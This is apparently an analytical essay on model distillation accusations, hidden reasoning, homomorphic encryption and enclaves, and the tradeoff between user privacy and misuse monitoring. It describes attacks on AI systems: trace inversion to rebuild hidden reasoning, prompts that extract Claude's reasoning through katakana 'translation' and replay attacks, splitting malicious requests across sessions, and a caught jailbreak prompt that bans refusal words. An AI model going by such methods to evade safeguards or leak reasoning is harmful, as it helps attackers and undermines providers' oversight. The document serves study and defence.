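Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. His argument concerns Anthropic's motives and whether distillation is wrong, and doesn't address whether the accounts existed. Anthropic's September report added SenseTime to the list of accused companies.

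In July, US officials claimed that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model through distillation. AI researchers responded that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The account numbers and the names behind them come from Anthropic, which has the server logs and competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic says unnamed industry partners saw the same activity in some cases, and it used its February post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Other American developers have made similar complaints. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent a memo to a congressional committee in February accusing DeepSeek and others.

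Three US agencies, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, backed the accusations on 8 September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies' support makes it more likely that the campaigns took place, but it isn't a test outsiders can repeat. It is also unclear how much the copied answers improved the accused companies' models, because the companies have strong researchers and training data of their own.

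### What a copy loses when the reasoning is hidden

Controlled experiments can answer part of that question. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, used DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher. R1 shows its full reasoning, so they could compare students that saw the reasoning with students that didn't. They also tested a way around the hiding, which they call trace inversion:

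1. The copier collects questions, full reasoning and answers from a weak open-weight model, and has another model summarise the reasoning.
2. The copier trains an inversion model to turn a question, a summary and an answer back into full reasoning.
3. The copier sends new questions to the teacher and runs its answers and summaries through the inversion model.
4. The student trains on the teacher's answers together with the rebuilt reasoning.

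The rebuilt reasoning only has to be a plausible route to the right answer, even if it differs from the teacher model's actual reasoning. The table gives the scores of one student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on MATH500 (competition mathematics) and JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics) after training on 10,000 examples.

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
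| R1's answers | 61.0% | 21.6% |
| R1's answers and summaries of its reasoning | 63.0% | 24.0% |
| R1's answers and reasoning rebuilt without summaries | 66.4% | 29.7% |
| R1's answers and reasoning rebuilt from summaries | 71.8% | 36.3% |
| R1's answers and real reasoning | 72.2% | 43.7% |

Hiding the reasoning worked well against a copier who trained directly on what was left, because training on the answers alone made the student worse than before. MATH500 is a weak test of the other methods, because Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's makers had already optimised it for that benchmark. On JEEBench, the real reasoning added 15.4 points, reasoning rebuilt from summaries added 8.0, and reasoning rebuilt without them added 1.4. In this test, then, a copier could get about half the benefit of the hidden reasoning with the summaries, and very little without them.

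Zhang and colleagues then copied a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, whose real reasoning they couldn't see. The 10,000 queries cost $173, which even RAND's amateur attacker (OC1) could afford. The researchers highlight a second student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 52.4% on MATH500 when trained on rebuilt reasoning and 16.4% when trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. But that comparison overstates the attack's benefit, because Llama had scored 42.1% before this training, so the rebuilt reasoning raised its score by about 10 points.

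The copier in that test had also used R1, a free model, to train the inversion model. Llama would have scored 59.6% if the copier had trained it directly on R1's own reasoning, a better result than it got from copying GPT-5.4 mini. With a much weaker helper, Llama reached 48.3% on MATH500 but gained almost nothing on JEEBench (16.8%, up from 16.6%), while Qwen gained 3.3 points on JEEBench. Rebuilt reasoning did not improve either student on coding problems.

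These results show that a copier can get around hidden reasoning, but not that doing so is always worthwhile. The method should help most when the teacher is far better than any model whose reasoning is public. More data also helps. When Zhang and colleagues went from 5,000 queries to 15,000, Qwen's score on MATH500 rose from 67.0% to 80.8%. The smallest campaign in Anthropic's February post was ten times the size of the larger run.

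A cheap attack on this scale produces a small model that is still much weaker than the model it copies. Building a rival to the best commercial models also requires a strong starting model and the chips to train it, which is why the accused copiers are AI companies rather than criminal gangs. Gangs benefit later if one of those companies publishes its model's weights.

### Getting the model to reveal its reasoning

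A copier may not need to reconstruct a model's reasoning if the model can be prompted to write it out. Anthropic's February post describes DeepSeek prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it down step by step. This is much like trace inversion, but with Claude as the inversion model, so the result is probably better than a weak model could produce.

Later prompts tried to extract Claude's real reasoning. Alibaba's fixed prompt told Claude to set out its reasoning before answering. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic accusa Alibaba e DeepSeek* describes another that asked Claude to act as a translator and convert its earlier working memory into Japanese, using only katakana script. Such unusual wording can get past a filter that looks for Claude's normal reasoning in the output. Moonshot and DeepSeek also used what Anthropic calls a replay attack between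 sessions to get around the technical protection. The last row of the table above applies to a copier who obtains the real reasoning, and hiding it from other customers has not prevented the copying.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposed showing customers a rewritten version of the full reasoning that people can follow but that works poorly as training data for another model. The paper's program, PART, deletes remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that led to it. People can read a result before its proof, but a language model generates text one token at a time and struggles to state a conclusion before working it out. The rewriting required about 4% more computation.

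A student model with 32 billion weights scored 54.17% on a 2024 mathematics competition after training on the original reasoning, and 46.88% after training on PART's version. The competition has 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. This protection is modest, and a copier could probably undo it by training an inversion model to put the steps back in order. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method can also work from the answers without using the displayed reasoning.

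### What customers and researchers lose

People use a model's reasoning to check its answers. If an accountant asks why a total differs from last year's, the full reasoning may reveal that the model misread a column, while a summary may mention only that the model compared the two years. Ding and colleagues found close matches for 91% of the original passages in PART's version and 18% in a summary. In a small study of 31 people, participants also found PART's version more informative than the summary. Neither measure shows whether people with only a summary miss more mistakes.

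Customers also pay for the hidden text. OpenAI charges for GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning tokens, and Zhang and colleagues calculated that the model typically writes about four of them for each token of summary. Another reason to hide reasoning, besides preventing copying, is that it can contain private information or a business customer's confidential instructions to the model.

Withholding outputs also makes it harder for outside researchers to test models. Some tests of dangerous knowledge compare the probabilities a model gives to several possible answers, so they can't be run when the interface hides those probabilities. Without seeing a model's reasoning, researchers may not be able to tell whether it reached a safe answer for a good reason or by luck. Providers' rules against copying are unlikely to deter companies that open thousands of fraudulent accounts, but they can prevent research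 into whether the hiding works. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret (2026)* studied how attackers extract hidden reasoning, but tested only open-weight models because the major providers' terms restrict extracting outputs or using them to train competing models.

The US agencies' advice could also distort safety research. They recommend that providers give suspected copiers shallower reasoning or an inconsistent style, or quietly switch them to a weaker model. For confirmed copiers, they suggest altering the answers without notice. If the suspicion is correct, this could spoil the copier's training data without affecting other customers. But a safety researcher who sends thousands of similar questions on one narrow subject looks a lot like a copier. If the provider silently altered that researcher's results, the published findings would describe a model that no ordinary customer uses.

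### Whether a copy inherits the safeguards

Anthropic wrote that illicit copies are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards. It gave no test results for this, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues measured whether their student models refused harmful requests. Part of the claim is true, because the filters, account bans and monitoring stay on the provider's servers.

A student model can learn refusals like any other behaviour, but only if the copier's data contains them. Someone who collects 10,000 answers to mathematics and coding problems will see hardly any refusals. The student then keeps whatever tendency to refuse it already had, though fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it. A copier who collects refusals can delete them before training.

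The copier can also choose which safeguards to add. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write replies that steered away from questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to do the same. DeepSeek may have used Claude to make its models more cautious about politics without copying any of Claude's caution about weapons.

The original model's refusals still limit what a copier can take. If Claude declines to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the copier gets no explanation to train on. Like filtering the training data, this protects specific dangerous knowledge better than general skills, because a student model can learn programming from harmless examples and apply it to an attack. Infobae reported that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, first targeted the cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced Fable model, found its defences harder to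 get past, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 instead. By Anthropic's account, stronger safeguards protected Fable but shifted the copying to another of the company's models.

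## Encrypting prompts and outputs, and what misuse monitoring loses

Anthropic found the copying campaigns by comparing prompts from different accounts, which it could do only because it could read them. Many honest customers would prefer that Anthropic couldn't read their prompts. A doctor may want help with a patient's notes, or a lawyer with a confidential contract, without showing either to the company that runs the model. Encrypting the connection to the provider doesn't prevent this, because the server decrypts the prompt before the model processes it.

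Two methods go further. Homomorphic encryption lets the server compute on a prompt without decrypting it, while an enclave decrypts it only in memory that the operator can't read. Both would protect the doctor and the lawyer, but they would hide a criminal's prompts from the operator just as well.

### One neuron, computed blind

Suppose a neuron has inputs 4 and 1 and weights 2 and 3. Its weighted sum is 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11. The user wants the server to calculate this sum without learning the 4, the 1 or the 11.

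In a toy version, the user picks a secret key, 101, and hides each input by adding a random multiple of it. The input 4 becomes 4 + 7 × 101 = 711, and the input 1 becomes 1 + 12 × 101 = 1,213. The server receives only 711 and 1,213, multiplies them by its weights, 2 and 3, and adds the results to get 2 × 711 + 3 × 1,213 = 5,061. The user divides 5,061 by 101 and keeps the remainder, which is 11. This works because 5,061 is the true answer, 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11, plus a multiple of 101.

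Anyone who guesses both inputs can break the toy version by subtracting them from the encrypted numbers to get 707 and 1,212. The largest number that divides both is the key. Real schemes prevent this by adding a small random error to every number. For example, the user could multiply the inputs by 10, then encrypt 40 as if it were 41 and 10 as if it were 9. With a larger key, the server's result would decrypt to 2 × 41 + 3 × 9 = 109, which the user rounds to 110 and divides by 10 to get 11. The errors grow as the server does more arithmetic, and once they reach 5, the rounding gives a wrong answer.

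For language models, researchers mostly use CKKS, an encryption scheme that handles fractions and allows slightly inexact results. It packs many numbers into one encrypted list, or ciphertext. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, each ciphertext holds up to 32,768 numbers. The server can add or multiply whole lists at once, but to combine numbers from different positions it must first rotate the list.

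Suppose a second neuron takes the same inputs with weights 5 and 7. The server has the encrypted list (4, 1) and makes a rotated copy, (1, 4). It multiplies the original by (2, 7) and the copy by (3, 5), which gives (8, 7) and (3, 20). Adding the two results gives (11, 27), the correct sums for both neurons. A real model needs a great many of these rotations.

### Why a transformer is harder

Weighted sums need only addition and multiplication, the operations CKKS supports. The activation function that follows is harder. To apply ReLU, for instance, the server would have to check whether the encrypted 11 is positive, but it can't see the number. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, also needs division, square roots and exponentials. One of its steps, softmax, uses exponentials and division to turn a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1. These proportions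 determine how much each token draws on the others.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, replaced these steps with polynomials, which are formulas made of additions and multiplications. A polynomial approximates another function well only over a limited range, and a wider range requires a longer formula. The team measured the values that arose when the model processed sample texts, then widened each range by 20%. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that an unusual prompt will produce values outside the range and get a bad answer.

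Softmax scores vary widely, so the server first divides them by 2 several times, calculates softmax on the smaller numbers, and then reverses each halving with the formula

softmax(2*x*)ᵢ = softmax(*x*)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(*x*)ⱼ².

If two tokens have proportions of 0.6 and 0.4, squaring the proportions gives 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing each square by their total, 0.52, gives 0.69 and 0.31, the correct proportions for scores twice as far apart. Each doubling requires another division, so the server needs another polynomial.

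Every multiplication also uses up part of a ciphertext's limited capacity for further multiplications. When little is left, the server has to refresh the ciphertext through a slow operation called bootstrapping. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed one refresh at 18.8 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, and a language model needs many.

Matrix multiplication can take most of the computing time, even though other steps are harder to design. When Fan and colleagues adapted an older method, THOR, to Meta's Llama-3-8B, one layer took 59 seconds. About three quarters of that went on matrix multiplication, mainly because the server had to keep converting the weights into a form that encrypted arithmetic can use. Their own system arranges the numbers so that it can reuse the converted weights, which helped cut the time for the whole model from 1,652 seconds to 366.

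### How fast it runs

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that homomorphic encryption was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models require. It has become much faster since then. The Llama-3-8B times below are for a prompt of 128 tokens, or about 100 English words.

| Model | System | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, about 110 million weights | THOR, as reported in 2025 | One A100 | 602 seconds |
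| BERT-Base | You and colleagues | One A100 | 24.6 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B, 8 billion weights | Fan and colleagues | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B | You and colleagues | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B | You and colleagues | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B | You and colleagues | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |

Without encryption, reading the same prompt takes about 2 trillion additions and multiplications, which an H100 can do in roughly a hundredth of a second. The best encrypted result on one H100 is therefore about 10,000 times slower, whereas an enclave adds a few percent to the running time. With encryption, eight H100s are less than four times as fast as one, because some steps can't start until others finish and the GPUs have to exchange data.

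The Llama figures from You and colleagues cover only reading the prompt. To write an answer, the server must run the model again for every new token. *Cachemir* speeds this up by keeping intermediate results from earlier tokens. The *Cachemir* paper estimates the system's total running time from measurements of separate parts, and rival systems' times from operation counts, so its comparisons are less reliable than timings of complete runs.

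Choosing each token is another problem, because the server has to find the highest score among numbers it can't read. The server could more simply send all the encrypted scores to the user, who would decrypt them and pick a token. But Carlini and colleagues used such full lists of scores to recover a model's last layer, and the provider would have no easy way to withhold part of the list.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a trillion-weight model would need more than three hours of H100 time to process 100 words. Their 2025 judgement therefore still holds for a commercial chatbot. Encryption is more realistic for a small model that only classifies text. You et al. ran BERT-Base in 4.94 seconds on eight H100s, which might be acceptable for a hospital that needs to classify a few sensitive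 letters.

### Who holds the key

Fan and colleagues built a system in which the user holds the secret key and the server stores the weights in plaintext. They state that they don't protect the weights. Encrypting prompts this way therefore doesn't make it any harder for an intruder on the server to copy the model.

A developer could do the reverse and encrypt the weights with its own key before sending them to a rented server. The server would compute encrypted answers and return them to the developer, which would decrypt them and pass them on to the user. In theory, this protects the weights better than an enclave does, because the server never has them in readable form. The developer could also read and filter every answer.

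The obstacle to encrypting the weights as well is speed, because multiplying two encrypted numbers is slower than multiplying an encrypted number by a plaintext weight. In Fan and colleagues' test of the older method, multiplying two encrypted tables together took 15% of the time spent on multiplying tables, but made up only about half a percent of the individual multiplications, by a rough count from the model's dimensions. If the weights were encrypted too, nearly all the work would be of this slower kind.

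| Arrangement | Who can decrypt | Who can read the answers | Weights on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | The provider | The provider and the user | In plaintext while running |
| Homomorphic encryption of prompts | The user | The user | In plaintext |
| Homomorphic encryption of weights | The developer | The developer and the user | Encrypted |
| Enclave for private prompts | The program in the enclave | The user | Hidden only if the developer also designs the enclave for that |

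A company that advertises "encrypted AI" may be hiding its users' prompts, its weights or both, and only hiding the prompts interferes with monitoring.

### A private service in use

Since homomorphic encryption is too slow for conversation, private AI services rely on protected hardware. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. By Apple's account, the device encrypts each request so that only a server running approved software can decrypt it. Apple publishes that software in a public log, and the device sends data only to servers whose attestation matches an entry in that log. The server decrypts the request in memory, runs the model, returns the answer, and then deletes the request and the answer.

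Apple says its engineers can't read requests, even while repairing a fault. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address. Apple still receives general technical data, such as error counts, and the few details it needs to send a request to the right model. Outside researchers can inspect the published software, but users have to trust that Apple built the chips as it claims. Users also can't keep the service private from Apple while letting someone else monitor it for misuse.

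Some providers offer businesses a weaker arrangement called zero data retention, in which they promise not to keep prompts and answers. The prompts still pass through the provider's servers in readable form, so an automatic filter can block a dangerous request as it arrives. But investigators who become suspicious a week later have no saved prompts or answers to review.

### What Anthropic found by reading prompts

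Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives unusually detailed evidence of what a provider can learn from prompts. It describes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research that could lead to medicines or weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the people and institutions and did not claim that the scientists meant harm.

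| Subject | What the automatic filter did | What Anthropic learned by looking further |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked it | The work was to take place at a military institute, and the request came through a platform serving dozens of researchers |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models | The researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks and probably had access to the virus |
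| Grant application on viruses related to smallpox | Allowed it | The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers |
| A catalogue of animal venoms and a program for designing new ones | Mostly allowed it | The work was part of a state-supported programme |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | Mostly allowed it | The researcher asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports |

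The filter worked best on the chikungunya application, which it stopped without human help. That request was more worrying because Anthropic's investigators found that the platform's developers had disguised its location, used a zero-data-retention service to hide content, and sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse. The developers also did some of their own work on ordinary accounts, where they described the researchers as customers who disliked Claude's blocks. If they had used the zero-data-retention service for everything, Anthropic would probably have learned much less.

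In the bird flu case, the filter limited the damage. Anthropic estimated that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. But Opus 5, one of its stronger models, drafted the entire smallpox-related application in about an hour. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

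Single requests can look harmless in other kinds of misuse too. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that wrote spying software, but its safeguards were less consistent when the group split the work into small pieces across several sessions. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personalities that talked to at least 25,000 people on dating apps in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and the fraud was visible only to someone who could see the whole operation.

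Bans didn't end all of this activity. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for connecting from countries it doesn't serve, a rule it can partly enforce without reading prompts.

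Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check its reports of these cases, and the company has an interest in concluding from them that providers need to retain some data to identify misuse. It chose the most notable cases and says they don't show that Claude is making biological attacks imminent. Monitoring also involves far more user accounts than these cases do. Anthropic used automatic safeguards and investigations to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse alone between March 2025 and March 2026.

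### Stolen and resold accounts

In October 2026, Symantec published a prompt it had caught with a decoy AI service. The attackers who sent it needed access to a model but not its weights. As Help Net Security reported, part of the prompt described reading files of passwords and keys as routine programming work. Another part cast the model as a fictional companion devoted to the attacker, treated any refusal as a betrayal, and banned words such as "illegal" and "ethical" from its replies about code. The request also described about 74 tools, including programs for breaking into websites and controlling a network of hijacked computers.

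A commercial provider that reads prompts could easily recognise a prompt like this, but if prompts were encrypted, the provider would have to rely on the model's refusals. Encryption would matter less for the hijacked models that companies run themselves, which may not be monitored anyway.

Google's researchers have studied the market for stolen access. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), a service called Jet Night sells unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a comparable legitimate subscription. One of its suppliers used a victim's stolen keys to make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million.

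Google found that average prices for AI accounts on the criminal forums it watches more than doubled in 2026, while the numbers of buyers and sellers rose sharply, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. In one case, an attacker entered a company's Google Cloud account using a login token that a developer had accidentally exposed. The attacker switched on Gemini, installed other AI software, made that software reachable from the internet, and applied for a larger GPU quota at the company's expense.

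Kirk's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes criminals who resell free trial credits, which they don't need to steal, as well as hijacked accounts. Their customers give up the privacy that an honest customer would want. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that the operator of one such service can see every prompt its customers send.

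A provider could still detect most of these thefts if prompts were encrypted, because it could count requests, check where they come from and notice a sudden rise in an account's bill. Jet Night has suffered several outages, probably because victims noticed the break-ins and cancelled their keys. Thieves who keep their use low are harder to spot, and one group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alarms. Anthropic would also have learned little about the bird flu researcher from counting requests, because the researcher sent thousands of messages over several weeks, as many programmers do.

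### The case for privacy

People tell chatbots things they would not put in an email, including symptoms, debts, legal troubles and plans to leave a violent partner. If the provider keeps a record, its employees may read it, an intruder may steal it and a court may order the provider to hand it over. Promising not to look at the record doesn't prevent any of this. If the provider can't read the conversations, it has no readable record to leak or hand over.

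Government surveillance is a real danger in many countries. In one of Anthropic's own cases, a consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, the system could produce a report on any phone number without a warrant. A state that wants every call record would also want its citizens' conversations with an AI model, and a service that kept those conversations private would protect the journalists and opposition figures such a state pursues.

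Monitoring also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It wrote that providers will gain insight into real-world use that even governments lack, and presented this as a security benefit. A scientist with an unpublished idea or a company with a trade secret could reasonably see this insight as a reason to avoid the service.

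The people monitoring is meant to stop often have alternatives. Techzine reported that Google found a group linked to China running open-weight models on hacked servers to avoid the monitoring of commercial APIs. Ordinary customers rarely take such steps, so most of the lost privacy is theirs, while the most capable attackers avoid being monitored.

Many countries allow messaging apps that hide messages from the company carrying them, even though criminals use them too, because the benefit to everyone else is so large. This precedent is weaker for AI models in one respect, because a messaging app passes on what its users already know, while a model can supply knowledge or labour they don't have. That difference hardly matters for questions about a rash or a divorce, but it makes the loss of monitoring hardest to justify when someone asks for help with a virus that could start a pandemic.

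### Putting the filter inside the enclave

A provider could try to keep both user privacy and misuse monitoring by running its misuse filter inside the enclave, next to the model. The filter would read each prompt and answer, and the user could use attestation to check what the program is allowed to send out. How much misuse this catches depends on what information leaves the enclave.

| What leaves the enclave | What the provider can do | What the user gives up |
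|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuse the request | Very little |
| A warning attached to the account | Suspend repeat offenders | The provider learns that the filter objected |
| The flagged conversation | Investigate, and report to the authorities | Privacy for anyone the filter flags, rightly or wrongly |

Blocking alone would have stopped the chikungunya application, but would not have revealed the platform behind it. The attacker could also have kept rewording a blocked request without the provider's knowledge until one version got through.

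Sending flagged conversations to human reviewers fixes this, but the reviewers also see harmless conversations. Suppose 10 out of a million conversations are dangerous, and the filter catches nine of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones. The reviewers would read about 1,000 harmless conversations to find the nine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want users to be able to confirm that an enclave processes their data only for essential inference and doesn't copy or log it for later access. An enclave that sends conversations to reviewers can't meet that requirement.

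Users would also have to trust the filter. If the provider publishes it in full, attackers can test prompts against their own copy until they find one that passes. If the provider keeps the filter's weights secret and publishes only the code that limits what leaves the enclave, users can't tell whether the filter flags weapons or political dissent. An independent auditor could examine the weights, but users would then have to trust the auditor.

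To detect misuse split across several sessions, the enclave would have to store earlier conversations, which it could encrypt with a key that only approved enclave software can use. A developer that discovered a new kind of misuse could then update the filter and run it on the stored conversations. But storing conversations creates the record that a private service is meant to avoid, and anyone who could approve new software could approve a program that reads them all.

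With homomorphic encryption, a provider could block dangerous requests without knowing which ones it had blocked. The server could calculate an encrypted verdict, 1 for safe and 0 for dangerous, and multiply the encrypted answer by it, so a dangerous request would return only zeros. Only the user could decrypt the verdict, so the provider could never ban the account. The filter would also need its own slow encrypted calculations, including a sharp yes-or-no decision, which polynomials approximate poorly.

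Providers can monitor some requests and keep others private. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, whose identity and institution it can check. A private service could refuse that kind of work and leave everything else unread. A patient could then ask about a diagnosis without being monitored, while a virologist who needed fuller help would have to apply for it and accept monitoring.
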